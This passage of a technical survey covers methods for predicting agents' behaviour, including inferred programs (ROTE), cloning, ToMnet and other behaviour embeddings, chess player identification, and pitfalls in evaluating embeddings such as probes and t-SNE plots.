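At the fork, one program might always go left, and another might go right when the agent is carrying post and left otherwise. Suppose the record now shows when the agent had post, and it had some on exactly the three visits when it went right. With ε = 0.1, the actions have a probability of 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ under the first program and 0.9¹⁰ under the second. With equal priors, the second program is 729 times as probable. But if none of the 30 programs uses the post, reweighting them can't add that rule. ROTE does replace programs that fit almost none of the actions, which helped in runs with only a few programs.

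The main tests took place on a 10 × 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. The researchers wrote ten agents by hand, including one that patrolled the walls clockwise and another that carried a green block towards a corner. They also recorded people on the same grid, and used a household simulator in which robots controlled by a language model did chores such as putting away toys.

ROTE had three competitors. One was a cloned policy. Another was AutoToM, a form of inverse planning in which a language model suggests goals and beliefs, and the system then weighs them by how well they explain the actions. The third was a language model that simply predicted the next action from a prompt. For the three methods that rely on language models, the best versions had these accuracies:

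| Method | Scripted agents, several steps ahead | People, several steps ahead | Household robots, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Language model alone | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |

Random guessing would be right 17% of the time on the grid, which has six actions, and about 5% of the time on the household test, which has 19. AutoToM never did much better than that. With two of the three language models tested, it scored exactly zero on every data set, which is far below chance and looks more like a software failure than a poor theory of behaviour. These results are therefore weak evidence about inverse planning in general, and especially about IRL with known features, which the study did not include.

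ROTE was also significantly more accurate than cloning on all three kinds of agent, but the two methods had very different inputs. On the grid, the cloned network learned from images, while ROTE's programs received a list of coordinates. The cloned network had about 900 trajectories from the ten scripted agents. ROTE had about 20 steps from the agent it was predicting, plus whatever its language model had learned about grid worlds and Python in training, so it is hard to say which method had more data.

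### How far scripted agents favour programs

The scripted agents were short programs with a few internal states, and the prompt told the language model to expect such a program. The true policy was therefore in the policy class, so it is unsurprising that programs did well here. Even so, some of ROTE's programs were crude. One published example for the grid moves in a random unblocked direction and picks up any block it lands on.

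The human data only partly removes this advantage, because the ten players were acting out the same ten scripts. ROTE's accuracy still fell from 52% to 33%. Another 25 people tried to predict the players' moves, and ROTE predicted the next move about as well as they did. It was more accurate than they were on some repetitive routines, such as going up and down between two walls, but less accurate on the clockwise patrol and when the player had a goal, such as moving the pink blocks to a corner.

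Jha and colleagues checked whether ROTE's accuracy came merely from repetition in agents' behaviour. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.06 with how often an agent repeated an action and 0.30 with how often it returned to the same state. They describe both correlations as extremely low, but 0.30 seems too high for that description.

The household robots are better evidence, because nobody wrote their behaviour as a fixed script. Requiring every program to have an explicit set of internal states barely changed accuracy on the scripted agents, from 48% to 46%, but lowered it from 54% to 44% on the household robots. So ROTE's success on the robots did not depend on the agents being simple state machines. However, ROTE had to predict only one action per task, the last one before the robot finished, and only the type of action, not its target. A simple rule can score well on such a test. Another of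 the published programs chooses "explore" whenever that tool is available, and uses its other rules only when it isn't.

Programs can be reused on new grids, an advantage that is hard to attribute to the choice of agents alone. An instruction such as "follow the wall anticlockwise" means the same thing on any grid. ROTE inferred programs from 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour on one grid, then used them to predict the agent's next ten moves on a different grid more accurately than all competing methods. Running a finished program is also much faster than querying a language model at every step, so ROTE's running time grows slowly as the forecast gets longer.

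### What decided the results

Banerjee and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb that cloning works when data are plentiful and the new situations resemble the old ones. The Overcooked recordings met those conditions, and cloning was the best or nearly the best predictor. The merging task did not, because the useful data came from a manoeuvre that the robot never tried, and the reward-based model did better. When the reward was known, a simulator was available and there were only a few minutes of a person's play, the policy distribution was a good substitute for cloning, while programs did best with routine behaviour.

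The reward-based models were also given very different information. In the merge, the model had the right features and needed to learn only their weights. The Overcooked models had the exact reward, but the ordinary Boltzmann model still failed because its choice rule could not represent habits. AutoToM had to infer the goals as well. We therefore can't assume that a good or bad result for reward-based models in one of these studies would hold in another.

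We can't put the three sets of results on one scale because the studies used different measures. The merge study measured the robot's reward, the Overcooked study mainly used log loss and game scores, and the ROTE study counted correct predictions. Only the merge study systematically varied the amount of training data, so we can't tell at what number of human recordings cloning would start to fall behind in Overcooked. No study compared programs with the policy distribution, and none of the robots worked with a real person.

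*AssistanceZero* (2025) comes closer to a common test by comparing eight models of human behaviour on how well they predict people, how well they perform the task alone, and how good an assistant becomes after training with them. The eight include Boltzmann-rational models, cloned policies, and a hybrid that plans for reward but starts from a cloned policy. A cloned policy that used the person's history predicted people better than one that used only the current state, which fits the commuter example.

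## Learning a behaviour embedding

Suppose half of the people in a building go left at a fork 90% of the time, and the other half go right 90% of the time. A single policy fitted to everybody gives left a probability of 50%, which is off by 40 percentage points for each person.

An observer who knows that these two types exist can do much better after watching somebody once. If a woman goes left, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is a left-goer from 50% to 90%, and the probability that her next turn is also left is

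0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

After a second left turn, she is a left-goer with probability 98.8%, and the forecast probability of another left turn rises to 89%. It can't go above 90%, because left-goers turn right 10% of the time. The average log loss is 0.69 nats with no observations, 0.47 after one and 0.41 after two. An observer who knew her type would have a loss of 0.33.

The forecast depends only on how many more left turns than right turns she has made, so three lefts and one right give the same forecast as two lefts. The difference between the two counts is already a behaviour embedding with a single number, and the same rule turns it into a forecast for everybody.

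Usually nobody knows the types in advance, so the observer has to learn a substitute for this calculation from the records of many agents. It trains the encoder, which produces the vector z, together with the second network, which predicts actions from z. Log loss is lowest when the predictions match those Bayes' rule would give for that population, so training pushes the networks towards those predictions without a list of types.

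Rabinowitz and colleagues checked this with their simplest agents, which had fixed probabilities for five moves. They drew the probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven they are. With α = 0.01, nearly every agent repeats one move, so seeing a move once should raise its predicted probability from 20% to 96%. With α = 3, most agents mix their moves, and the same observation should raise it only to 25%. The researchers trained a separate observer on 1,000 agents for each value of α, and each observer's forecasts came close to the exact ones. Observers predicted less well when tested on agents drawn with a different α from the one used in training.

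### Which part of the record to use

If the encoder reads the same steps that the second network has to predict, it can copy the actions into z. The loss then falls, but z may not help predict the agent's actions on the next walk. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by computing z from one episode (a complete run, such as one morning's walk) and using it to predict the same agent's actions in another.

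Old and recent episodes can carry different information. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who choose among 24 places and sometimes wrongly believe that a place is closed. The model has one encoder for ten random episodes from a pedestrian's past, another for five recent episodes and a third for the current walk so far. Someone who usually goes to a certain café but hasn't been there lately may believe that it has closed, and a single average over all their walks would hide the change.

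The recordings can also contain shortcuts. Suppose everyone recorded going to the archive uses the front entrance, and everyone recorded going to the kitchen uses the back entrance. An encoder can then tell the two groups apart by the entrance alone, and z will be wrong when someone going to the archive uses the back entrance. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, describe this as identifying an agent from the states it visits, or from how often it takes each action, instead of from how its actions depend on the state.

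They address this by removing the encoder. They train a shared network to predict actions from the state and z, then freeze it. For each new episode, they adjust z in 40 small steps to bring the network's predictions closer to the observed actions. They tested this on a simulated one-legged robot, with test data chosen to make such shortcuts unreliable. On the larger sets of longer episodes, a simple classifier could identify the robot's policy perfectly from the fitted vectors, while vectors from encoders did worse. The fitted vectors were less successful with chess players, whose repeated openings and move habits may give encoders a legitimate clue. Fitting also takes more computation for each new agent than running an encoder once.

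### Averaging, memory and attention

The simplest encoder turns each state–action pair into a short vector and averages the vectors. Averaging works for a record of any length, but it loses the order of events.

Averaging also discards the amount of evidence. One left turn and two left turns have the same average, although the exact forecasts are 82% and 89%. A sum keeps this information. Rabinowitz and colleagues add up one vector per past episode. Averaging can also give an important step too little weight. Several models that Doering and colleagues tested predicted destinations slightly less accurately from a complete walk than from its first 90%, because the last step, where the pedestrian arrives, counted no more than any other.

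A recurrent encoder reads the record one step at a time and updates a running memory, so it can use the order of events and has an up-to-date vector at every step. This suits a helper that must decide while the woman is still walking. An attention-based encoder, or transformer, compares the steps with one another directly, so a single revealing turn early in a long walk can still strongly affect z, but its computation usually grows with the square of the record's length.

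### Size and uncertainty

There is no general rule for how many numbers an embedding should have. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that two were enough for the simplest agents they studied, but training went badly when they tried two on more varied agents, so they used eight. Grover and colleagues used 100 for wrestling robots and 5 for agents that follow short messages. A vector that is too small leaves out real differences between agents, while one that is too large can encode chance details of the particular episodes.

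A short description of a policy can be at least as useful as a complete one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, tried to predict how much a poker player would win against an opponent that plays at random. In Leduc poker, a small research version of the game, a table of everything the player might do has 2,808 entries. A linear model that used this table had a squared error 22% below that of always guessing the average. With learned vectors of 128 numbers, the reduction was 28% or 32%, depending on the method. In Kuhn poker, a smaller game, the table has only 24 entries and did about as well as the learned vectors.

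The encoder can also return a distribution over z, usually as a mean and a spread for each component. Ideally, the spread is wide after one observation and narrow after many. A single vector, such as the sum, can also encode uncertainty, but the next network then has to learn to extract it.

### What each training loss keeps

The encoder learns to keep whatever reduces its training loss. The most common loss is the one for *predicting actions*:

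L = −log π(a | s, z)

The embedding keeps information that distinguishes agents' choices in the recorded situations. If no fire alarm rang in the recordings, it doesn't capture how people would react to one. It also gives little weight to rare choices, even decisive ones such as the turn towards the archive.

Researchers therefore often add other things to predict. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate vectors to predict a partner's actions, the partner's observations, future states and the acting agent's own future rewards. When they trained a policy with each vector in four games, every type did badly in at least one. Predicting observations worked well in Kuhn poker, where the opponent's observations include its hidden card. Predicting actions was generally poor but competitive in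 a football game.

A second kind of loss trains the encoder to tell agents apart. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a transformer takes a team's recent history and estimates which of M known teams produced it. The loss is −log p(m), where p(m) is the probability the transformer assigns to the correct team m. The embedding therefore keeps anything that distinguishes a team, including habits that make no difference to the acting agent. The loss also separates teams that behave almost identically. In the building with forty visitors, it would push apart the embeddings of the twenty going to the archive, although the helper should open the door for all of them.

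If the training data include labels, the encoder can learn to predict *a known goal or skill*. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) does this in Overcooked, with labels such as "intends to pick up an onion". If c is 1 when the label applies and 0 when it doesn't, and p is the predicted probability, the loss for each label is

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

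The output is easy to read, but the loss gives the network no reason to keep anything that the labels leave out.

Doering and colleagues train a model with labels for each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs about which places are open. The model predicts the destination using only the current walk and its estimates of those preferences and beliefs. They compared it with a second model that learned from the same labels but could use its full vectors for the prediction, and with a third trained without labels. The test used new pedestrians with combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training. Halfway through a walk, the first model predicted the right destination 38.0% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the second and 28.3% for the third. In this test, the labels helped much more when the model had to base its prediction on the estimated preferences and beliefs.

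The estimated beliefs contributed little, however. The model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 33% for finding places that pedestrians wrongly thought were closed. Removing beliefs changed the accuracy in the standard tests by less than one percentage point. The simulated pedestrians also chose their destinations exactly as the model assumes, which real pedestrians may not do.

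*Variational reconstruction* charges the encoder for the information it puts into z:

L = −E[log p(actions | states, z)] + β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z))

Here τ is the recorded trajectory, q is the distribution that the encoder returns, and p(z) is a fixed prior, usually a standard normal distribution. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far q is from the prior. At the fork with two types, storing a person's type adds about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, and knowing the type reduces the prediction loss by about 0.37 nats per turn. With β = 1, it therefore takes two turns for the reduction to exceed the added divergence. If β is too large, the encoder stores nothing and everybody gets the same z.

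Finally, the encoder can learn from *the downstream reward alone*. It has no prediction objective, and training changes z only to raise the acting agent's return. For the helper at the door, z then needs to contain little more than whether the visitor is likely to go to the archive. The drawback is a weak training signal. If the helper's policy ignores z at first, small changes to z don't affect the reward, so the encoder can't learn from them. A z that is ideal for opening doors may also be useless for the next task.

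Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compromised by training four encoders on prediction and using the reward only to decide how to mix the resulting vectors. The mixture matched or beat the best single vector in three of the four games and came a close second in the fourth, Kuhn poker.

### The Theory of Mind network

Rabinowitz and colleagues' Theory of Mind network (ToMnet) separates what is typical of an agent from what it is doing now. The *character net* takes past episodes as input and produces a character embedding, which stays fixed during the current episode. The *mental state net* takes the character embedding and the current episode so far, and updates its output at every step. In the office building, the character embedding might encode that a woman usually goes to the archive, while the mental state net's output might encode that she has just turned back towards the entrance.

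A *prediction net* then takes both outputs and the current state. It has several "heads", each of which makes a different forecast:

- the probability of each next action;
- the probability that the agent will have picked up each object by the end of the episode;
- the share of its time that the agent will spend in each square, with the near future counting for more.

Training minimises the unweighted sum of the log losses for these forecasts. The second and third heads encourage the embedding to keep information about an agent's destination, even when that information does little to help predict the next step.

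The researchers first tried agents that planned perfectly on an 11 × 11 grid with walls and four objects. Each agent strongly preferred one object. After the network had observed one past episode of an agent, its forecasts for that agent in a new maze looked much like the agent's real behaviour. When the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object ended up close together, even if the network had learned only to predict next actions. The embedding thus contained the main fact about each agent's reward, which object it preferred, although the network never estimated a reward function.

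In another version, a fifth of the agents were penalised so heavily for walking that they usually took the nearest object. If an agent had made a long detour to an object, the network predicted that it would seek the same one in the next maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network mostly predicted that it would take the nearest one again.

The harder test used agents that had themselves learned by reinforcement learning. Some were blind but had a memory, some saw a 5 × 5 window around them but had no memory, and others had both. The network learned from 120 agents and had to predict 120 new ones. Its average losses on the new agents were:

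| Input besides the current state | Next action | Objects picked up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Mental state | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Character embedding | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, but with another agent's character embedding | 1.69 | 0.78 |

The character embedding accounts for most of the improvement in forecasting objects, which makes sense because an agent's favourite object doesn't change. Both inputs help predict the next action. With the wrong agent's embedding, the action loss is higher than the 1.61 nats from guessing uniformly among the five actions, so the network relied heavily on the embedding.

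At first the researchers saw no pattern in this embedding's eight numbers. They then added a variational penalty and slowly raised β from 0 to 0.01. Four numbers fell back to the prior, two separated the three kinds of agent, and the remaining two encoded the agent's favourite object. For blind agents, which can't show a preference for an object they can't see, those last two also stayed at the prior.

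The embedding split the agents that had sight but no memory into two groups, a division the researchers hadn't known about. When they compared the forecasts for each group, they found that one group followed walls on the right and the other followed walls on the left.

The network's predictions also accounted for agents' false beliefs. When an agent reached an intermediate goal, there was a 10% chance that the objects would swap places, sometimes outside its field of view. Although the network received the whole map, it predicted that an agent that couldn't have seen the swap would mostly carry on towards the old location. It did this even when the training data contained no swaps. However, it modelled the limits of the agents' sight imprecisely, and predicted some reaction to changes that were too far away for them to see.

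These were all small grid worlds in which the observer saw everything and never took part. To predict beliefs explicitly, the network also needed training data in which the agents reported their beliefs, and people rarely provide that.

### Adding a loss that separates agents

ToMnet had no loss that told it to keep agents apart. Grover and colleagues added one in the same year. Each training step works like this:

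1. Take two episodes by one agent and one episode by another.
2. Compute a vector for each by averaging over its steps. Call the first agent's vectors r and p, and the other agent's vector n.
3. Use r to predict the actions in the episode that gave p. The log loss of these predictions is the imitation loss.
4. Compute the identification loss, (1 + exp(‖r − n‖ − ‖r − p‖))⁻², where ‖r − n‖ is the distance between r and n.
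5. Add the two losses, with a weight λ on the second, and adjust the networks.

The identification loss is 0.25 when r is equally far from p and n. It falls to 0.01 when p is 1 away from r and n is 3 away, and rises to 0.78 when those distances are swapped.

They tried the method on 25 simulated four-legged robots that wrestle one another, and on a game in which a speaker sends a short binary message to guide a listener to one of three landmarks. To see whether the vectors identified agents, they divided the average distance between vectors of the same agent by the average distance between vectors of different agents. A ratio of 1 means the vectors don't distinguish agents at all.

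| Training loss | Wrestlers: known agents | Wrestlers: new agents | Listeners: known agents | Listeners: new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Identification | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Surprisingly, imitation alone separated the wrestlers slightly better than the identification loss, which was designed to tell agents apart. Presumably the wrestlers moved so differently that anything useful for predicting their actions also identified them. The identification loss did best for the listeners, but no method separated new listeners well. Each listener had trained with only two speakers, so the encoder had seen little variety.

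Grover and colleagues then trained new wrestlers against five opponents, with or without the opponent's vector as an extra input. All of them learned to beat those five almost every time, but those with vectors won more often against five unfamiliar opponents. In direct matches, a wrestler with vectors from the combined loss beat one without vectors 67% of the time. In the message game, the average reward with new listeners rose from −19.0 to −17.2. These gains are modest and come from a handful of opponents and listeners.

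Eight years later, Wang and colleagues compared this method with a transformer trained only to recognise which episodes came from the same player. In Leduc poker, a linear classifier using the transformer's vectors picked the right player out of 500 in 58% of cases, compared with 39% using vectors from Grover and colleagues' method. But the older method was better at predicting the result of a match between two players, reducing the squared error by 19%, compared with 9% for the transformer. Wang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the older method's imitation loss, which makes the vector describe what a player does. That is plausible, but the methods also have different encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

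Neither method helped much in choosing a strategy against a new opponent. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the strategy with the best average record earned 0.343 per game. Using the transformer's vectors to choose a strategy raised this to 0.351, while the older method's vectors brought no improvement. The best choice for each opponent would have earned 0.538. So a vector can identify an opponent well without containing most of the information needed to beat it.

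### Teams of unfamiliar partners

Both 2018 encoders take the modelled agent's own trajectories as input. But in many team games, an agent sees only part of what its partners do and has to adapt during the game. *PACT* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for teams whose members come from several separately trained groups.

In PACT, each controlled agent runs a recurrent encoder over its own observations and actions. A small network turns the encoder's output into a separate vector of 64 numbers for each teammate. During training, two decoders use this vector to reconstruct the teammate's current observation and predict its action. Training uses the teammate's true observations and actions as targets, but afterwards the agent needs only its own history.

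This part resembles an earlier method, POAM, which *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as ordinary reinforcement learning plus a vector that predicts the other agents' behaviour. PACT adds a loss based on "phenotypes", or styles of play. The researchers create these styles by training groups of teammates with different rewards. For example, some earn more for attacking and others for keeping their distance.

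For a vector z_q, let P be the set of other vectors in the batch with the same style. The added loss is the average over all r in P of

−log [exp(sim(z_q, z_r)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z_q, z_s)/τ)]

The sum runs over every other vector z_s in the batch. The similarity, sim, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and the temperature τ is 0.05. Suppose the batch contains two other vectors, one with the same style as z_q and one with a different style. If their similarities to z_q are 0.9 and 0.8 respectively, the loss is 0.13, but swapping the two values raises it to 2.13. Grover and colleagues' identification loss pushes any two individuals apart, whereas this loss pulls individuals together if they play in the same style.

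Zhang and colleagues use a small game to show why an agent may need to know its teammates' styles. The agent has two teammates with different styles, drawn from A, B and C. It should choose action 0 if the styles are A and C, and action 1 otherwise. Suppose its vector is the same for the pairs A–B and A–C, as it would be if it recorded only that the teammates differ. If the agent chooses 1 with probability p in both cases, it succeeds with probability p in the first and 1 − p in the second. Even if it always succeeds with B–C, its average success rate over the three pairs is therefore at most two-thirds.

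The last component, a graph network, combines the teammates' vectors in two rounds so that each vector reflects the rest of the team.

The researchers tested PACT on a chase game and four battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with teammates whose styles were absent from training. The table compares it with POAM and with an agent that learned from the reward alone:

| Task | Reward alone | POAM | PACT |
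|---|---|---|---|
| Chase (average return) | 6.5 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| 3 against 4 (wins) | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| 5 against 6 (wins) | 8% | 8% | 11% |
| 8 against 9 (wins) | 44% | 48% | 52% |
| 10 against 11 (wins) | 50% | 60% | 67% |

PACT did best on all five tasks, with an average relative gain of 21% over the best alternative. Because the gain is relative, the increase from 10% to 13% counts for more than the one from 60% to 67%. With only five training runs per method, the 95% confidence intervals for PACT and POAM overlap on every task. PACT also used style labels during training, which POAM did not.

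When Zhang and colleagues added the new components one at a time in the 5-against-6 battle, the graph network improved the results and the style loss improved them further. They also plotted the vectors of teammates with two different styles, which overlapped in POAM but were clearly separated in PACT. However, the plotted PACT vectors come from an extra layer used only for the style loss. The policy uses the vectors from before that layer, and the plot doesn't show whether those are separated too.

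## Checking what an embedding has captured

The numbers in a behaviour embedding are unlabelled, so researchers need tests to find out what the embedding describes. Each test can give a good result for the wrong reason, so using more than one is safer.

### New episodes, then new agents

The most basic test is to compute z from some of an agent's episodes and measure the log loss of predictions for its other episodes. The result means little unless it is compared with the log loss of the same predictor without z.

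An embedding can pass this test merely by identifying the agent. Suppose the encoder has learned to recognise each of the forty regular visitors to the office building, and the second network has memorised where each of them goes. Predictions of where these visitors will go on new mornings will be excellent, but the networks will be useless for predicting a forty-first visitor. The next test therefore uses agents that were absent from training.

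Grover and colleagues call success with new pairings of known agents "weak generalisation" and success with new agents "strong generalisation". When they predicted match outcomes from their wrestlers' vectors, trained on both training losses, accuracy was 73% for known wrestlers and 56% for new ones. The vectors still separated the new wrestlers as well as the known ones. An encoder can evidently distinguish new agents even when its vectors for them are much less useful for another task.

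### Reading a goal or skill from the vector

If researchers know the agents' goals, they can train a simple classifier, often called a *probe*, to predict the goal from z. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it only computes weighted sums of the numbers in z, because a more powerful network might compute the goal from raw details that the encoder had copied from the record. Researchers also need to test the probe on agents it wasn't trained on, because with 100 agents and 128 numbers per agent, a linear classifier can generally fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

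If the probe succeeds, z contains something correlated with the goal, but this may be a shortcut, such as the entrance people used. The network that receives z may also not use this information. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because z may contain the goal in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

### Identifying chess players

Researchers also test whether an encoder's vectors identify the same agent in a new setting. They compute two vectors from separate sets of an agent's episodes and check whether these are closer to each other than to other agents' vectors. Chess suits this test well because millions of people have left complete records of their moves.

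In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder on 63.7 million online games by 16,181 amateurs. The encoder turns each game into a vector of 512 numbers, and a player's vector is the average of their games' vectors. The training loss pulls each game's vector towards those of the same player's other games and away from those of other players' games. To identify an unnamed player from 100 games, the researchers picked the candidate whose vector, based on 100 other games, was closest.

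Many players memorise a few openings and repeat them, so the researchers also ran the test without the early moves. Their baseline was a record of five consecutive moves from each game.

| Candidates | Moves used | Encoder | Five-move baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 amateurs | Whole game | 98% | 93% |
| 2,844 amateurs | From move 15 | 86% | 24% |
| 41,184 amateurs | From move 15 | 54% | 8% |
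| 2,157 top-ranked players | Whole game | 55% | 65% |
| 2,157 top-ranked players | From move 15 | 31% | 4% |

The 98% result is less impressive than it looks, since five opening moves are nearly enough to identify an amateur. The 86% result is much stronger evidence, and it comes from players absent from training. The encoder also identified over 92% of 522 players whose ratings were within 100 points of one another, so it was detecting more than playing strength. Top-ranked players were harder to identify, partly because the training data contained only amateurs. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) adds that strong players behave more alike.

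Leaving out the first moves doesn't remove the influence of the opening, which still shapes the position at move 15. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained an encoder only on moves from the 15th onwards, it identified 39% of 232 players, compared with 99% for the main encoder on the same task. They conclude that the main encoder probably uses what it learned about openings even when it sees only later moves. They also split individual players' games as White by whether the first move was e4 or d4, the two most common choices. On average, the vectors for a player's two sets of games were as far apart as those of two different people. The encoder therefore does badly when a player changes openings, which is arguably the most relevant new setting.

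An earlier study, *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), fitted a separate model to each of 400 players and identified players by which model best predicted their moves. Accuracy was 98.3% with all the moves from 100 games, but only 11% with the later moves from 10 games. When the researchers kept only serious mistakes, accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9%. So a player's errors are especially distinctive, and a model that assumes optimal play would treat them as noise or wrongly infer preferences from them.

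McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that the same method could link an anonymous account to its owner's main one. They point out that marginalised people often benefit most from anonymity. They also note that others could apply the method to more sensitive records, such as driving or mobile phone locations. Chess players can get some protection by varying their openings, but this makes the person who wants to stay anonymous responsible for doing so.

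### Accuracy as observations accumulate

Predictions should improve as the encoder sees more of an agent. At the fork with two types of walker, the best possible loss was 0.47 nats after one turn and 0.41 after two, so an encoder that stays at 0.47 after two turns is not making full use of the second. For most agents, nobody knows the best possible loss, so when an encoder's loss levels off, it may have reached its limit or there may be nothing more to learn. In McIlroy-Young and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose steeply at first and began to level off at around 50 games.

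Predicting a particular chess player's moves used to take far more data than identifying that player. Earlier individual models needed about 5,000 games to improve on a general model of players with similar ratings. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing that many games takes roughly 1,000 hours. The paper's system, Maia4All, first learns vectors for frequent players at 11 levels of strength. For a new player, a second network finds the frequent players with the most similar style and averages their vectors. Training then adjusts only this average to fit the new player's moves.

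| Games by the new player | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (general model for the player's rating) | 51.5% |
| 20 | 53.2% |
| 50 | 53.3% |
| 200 | 53.5% |
| 500 | 53.7% |

The total improvement is about two moves in a hundred, and most of it comes from the first 20 games. People don't always make the same move in the same position, so no model could predict close to 100% of moves. The network that matches players by style could also pick the right person out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy from about 20 games, although these players were in its training set.

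*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) represents each of 47,864 players as a vector of 256 numbers, learned from 244 million games. Given 100 games from each player, the system identified 94.4% of a sample of known players from among all 47,864, and 87.6% of new players from among 10,000. It predicted 59.0% of moves correctly, compared with 54.4% for a general model. It also had about 5 million more weights than the general model, so the vectors may not account for the whole gain.

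Omi and colleagues also took 50 players, split each player's games into 50 parts with different dates and opponents, and fitted a vector to each part. Vectors for the same player were far more similar than vectors for different players.

### Swapping one agent's vector for another's

Researchers can test how much the predictor relies on the differences between agents' vectors by giving it another agent's vector and seeing how its predictions change. None of the tests so far isolates this. In Rabinowitz and colleagues' experiment, the swap made the predictions worse than random guessing. Such a large effect can be partly an artefact, because the swap may create combinations of inputs that never occurred in training.

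Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, ran the swap test on eight of the world's best chess players, including Magnus Carlsen. One method replaced the network's player-rating input with 128 learned numbers. Another used 32 numbers per player to adjust a general model's probabilities for its five most likely moves. Hanna scored about 47,000 held-out positions with the player's own vector, the other seven players' vectors and the general model.

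With both methods, each player's own vector gave the best predictions of the eight. If the vectors were interchangeable, the chance of this would be about one in 17 million for each method. But the differences in log loss were tiny:

| Method | Own vector's advantage over the general model | Own vector's advantage over other players' vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the rating | 0.007 nats | 0.004 nats |
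| Adjusting five moves | 0.009 nats | 0.020 nats |

In the first row, another grandmaster's vector also beats the general model, by roughly 0.002 nats. About a third of the improvement is therefore not specific to the player, which a comparison with the general model alone would not have shown. In the second row, using someone else's vector is worse than using no vector.

An advantage of 0.02 nats per move raises the probability of the actual move only slightly, for example from 50% to 51%. Over 800 moves, or about 20 games, the advantage adds up to 16 nats, or odds of about nine million to one. This helps explain how a model can identify people very reliably while hardly improving the prediction of their next move.

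Hanna also tested whether the vectors produced realistic games. The training data excluded all games between the eight players. Hanna then had models of the players play each other 10,000 times per pair and compared these games with 1,609 real ones. With the five-move method, the correct assignment of vectors to names matched the real choice of openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments. For wins, draws and losses, it ranked 8,096th. These vectors therefore captured the players' openings much better than what decides their results.

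Omi and colleagues changed players' vectors in a chosen direction instead of swapping whole vectors. They took players whose moves scored high on a trait such as "king danger", averaged their vectors and subtracted the average for all players. When they added this difference to 2,000 other players' vectors, the model's predicted moves shifted towards the trait, with modest effects on other traits. This shows that the vector controls the model's play, but not that a real player who became more aggressive would play that way.

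### Why a tidy plot is weak evidence

Papers often include a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, with a colour for each goal or type of agent. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP make these plots by keeping each point close, where possible, to its nearest neighbours in the full space. Separate clusters of colour do not by themselves show that the encoder has discovered distinct types.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no clusters. This is possible because adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's result. Suppose two agents of the same type are 1 apart and two agents of different types are 2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104, or distances of 10.05 and 10.20. The plot is identical even though the types are now barely distinguishable.

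Bergam and colleagues also show that changing the distances by about 1% can produce a completely different plot, and that adding a single point can break up two clear clusters. t-SNE cannot show one point as far away from all the others, so a plot may hide an agent that behaves unlike any other. Other researchers have proved that t-SNE does show clusters that are well separated in the data. A cluster in the plot may therefore be real, but confirming this takes another test. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) recommends using such plots to explore, and running any classification or clustering on vectors with more dimensions.

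The choice of colours also affects what people see. McIlroy-Young and colleagues coloured top players by their favourite first move and found clear groups, although they computed the vectors only from move 15 onwards. In Tang and colleagues' plot, the players form a line from weak to strong. The first plot mainly shows openings and the second mainly shows strength, though both patterns are easy to describe as "style". A plot without a pattern is no better as evidence, since Rabinowitz and colleagues at first saw none in vectors that their network relied on heavily.

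Measurements made on a two-dimensional map have similar problems. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) modelled 16 past champions. Individual vectors raised the share of correctly predicted moves only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Letting the model search ahead lowered that share to 26.3% but brought the overall distribution of moves closer to the champion's, reducing the divergence from 0.141 to 0.101 (0 means identical). Sogliuzzo and colleagues reasonably argue that accuracy is a poor measure of style because people's choices vary. But they measured the divergence on a 15 × 15 grid over a UMAP map, and they acknowledge that the search and the compression may simply have smoothed out differences. A divergence of 0.101 is also as large as the smallest they found between two different champions.

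### Partner models without a dedicated module

Probes can also test for information about a partner in an agent that has no encoder. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Overcooked with partners who differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup. Each agent could assign its partner either job. The agents were ordinary recurrent networks trained only on the game's reward, which came mostly from delivering soup.

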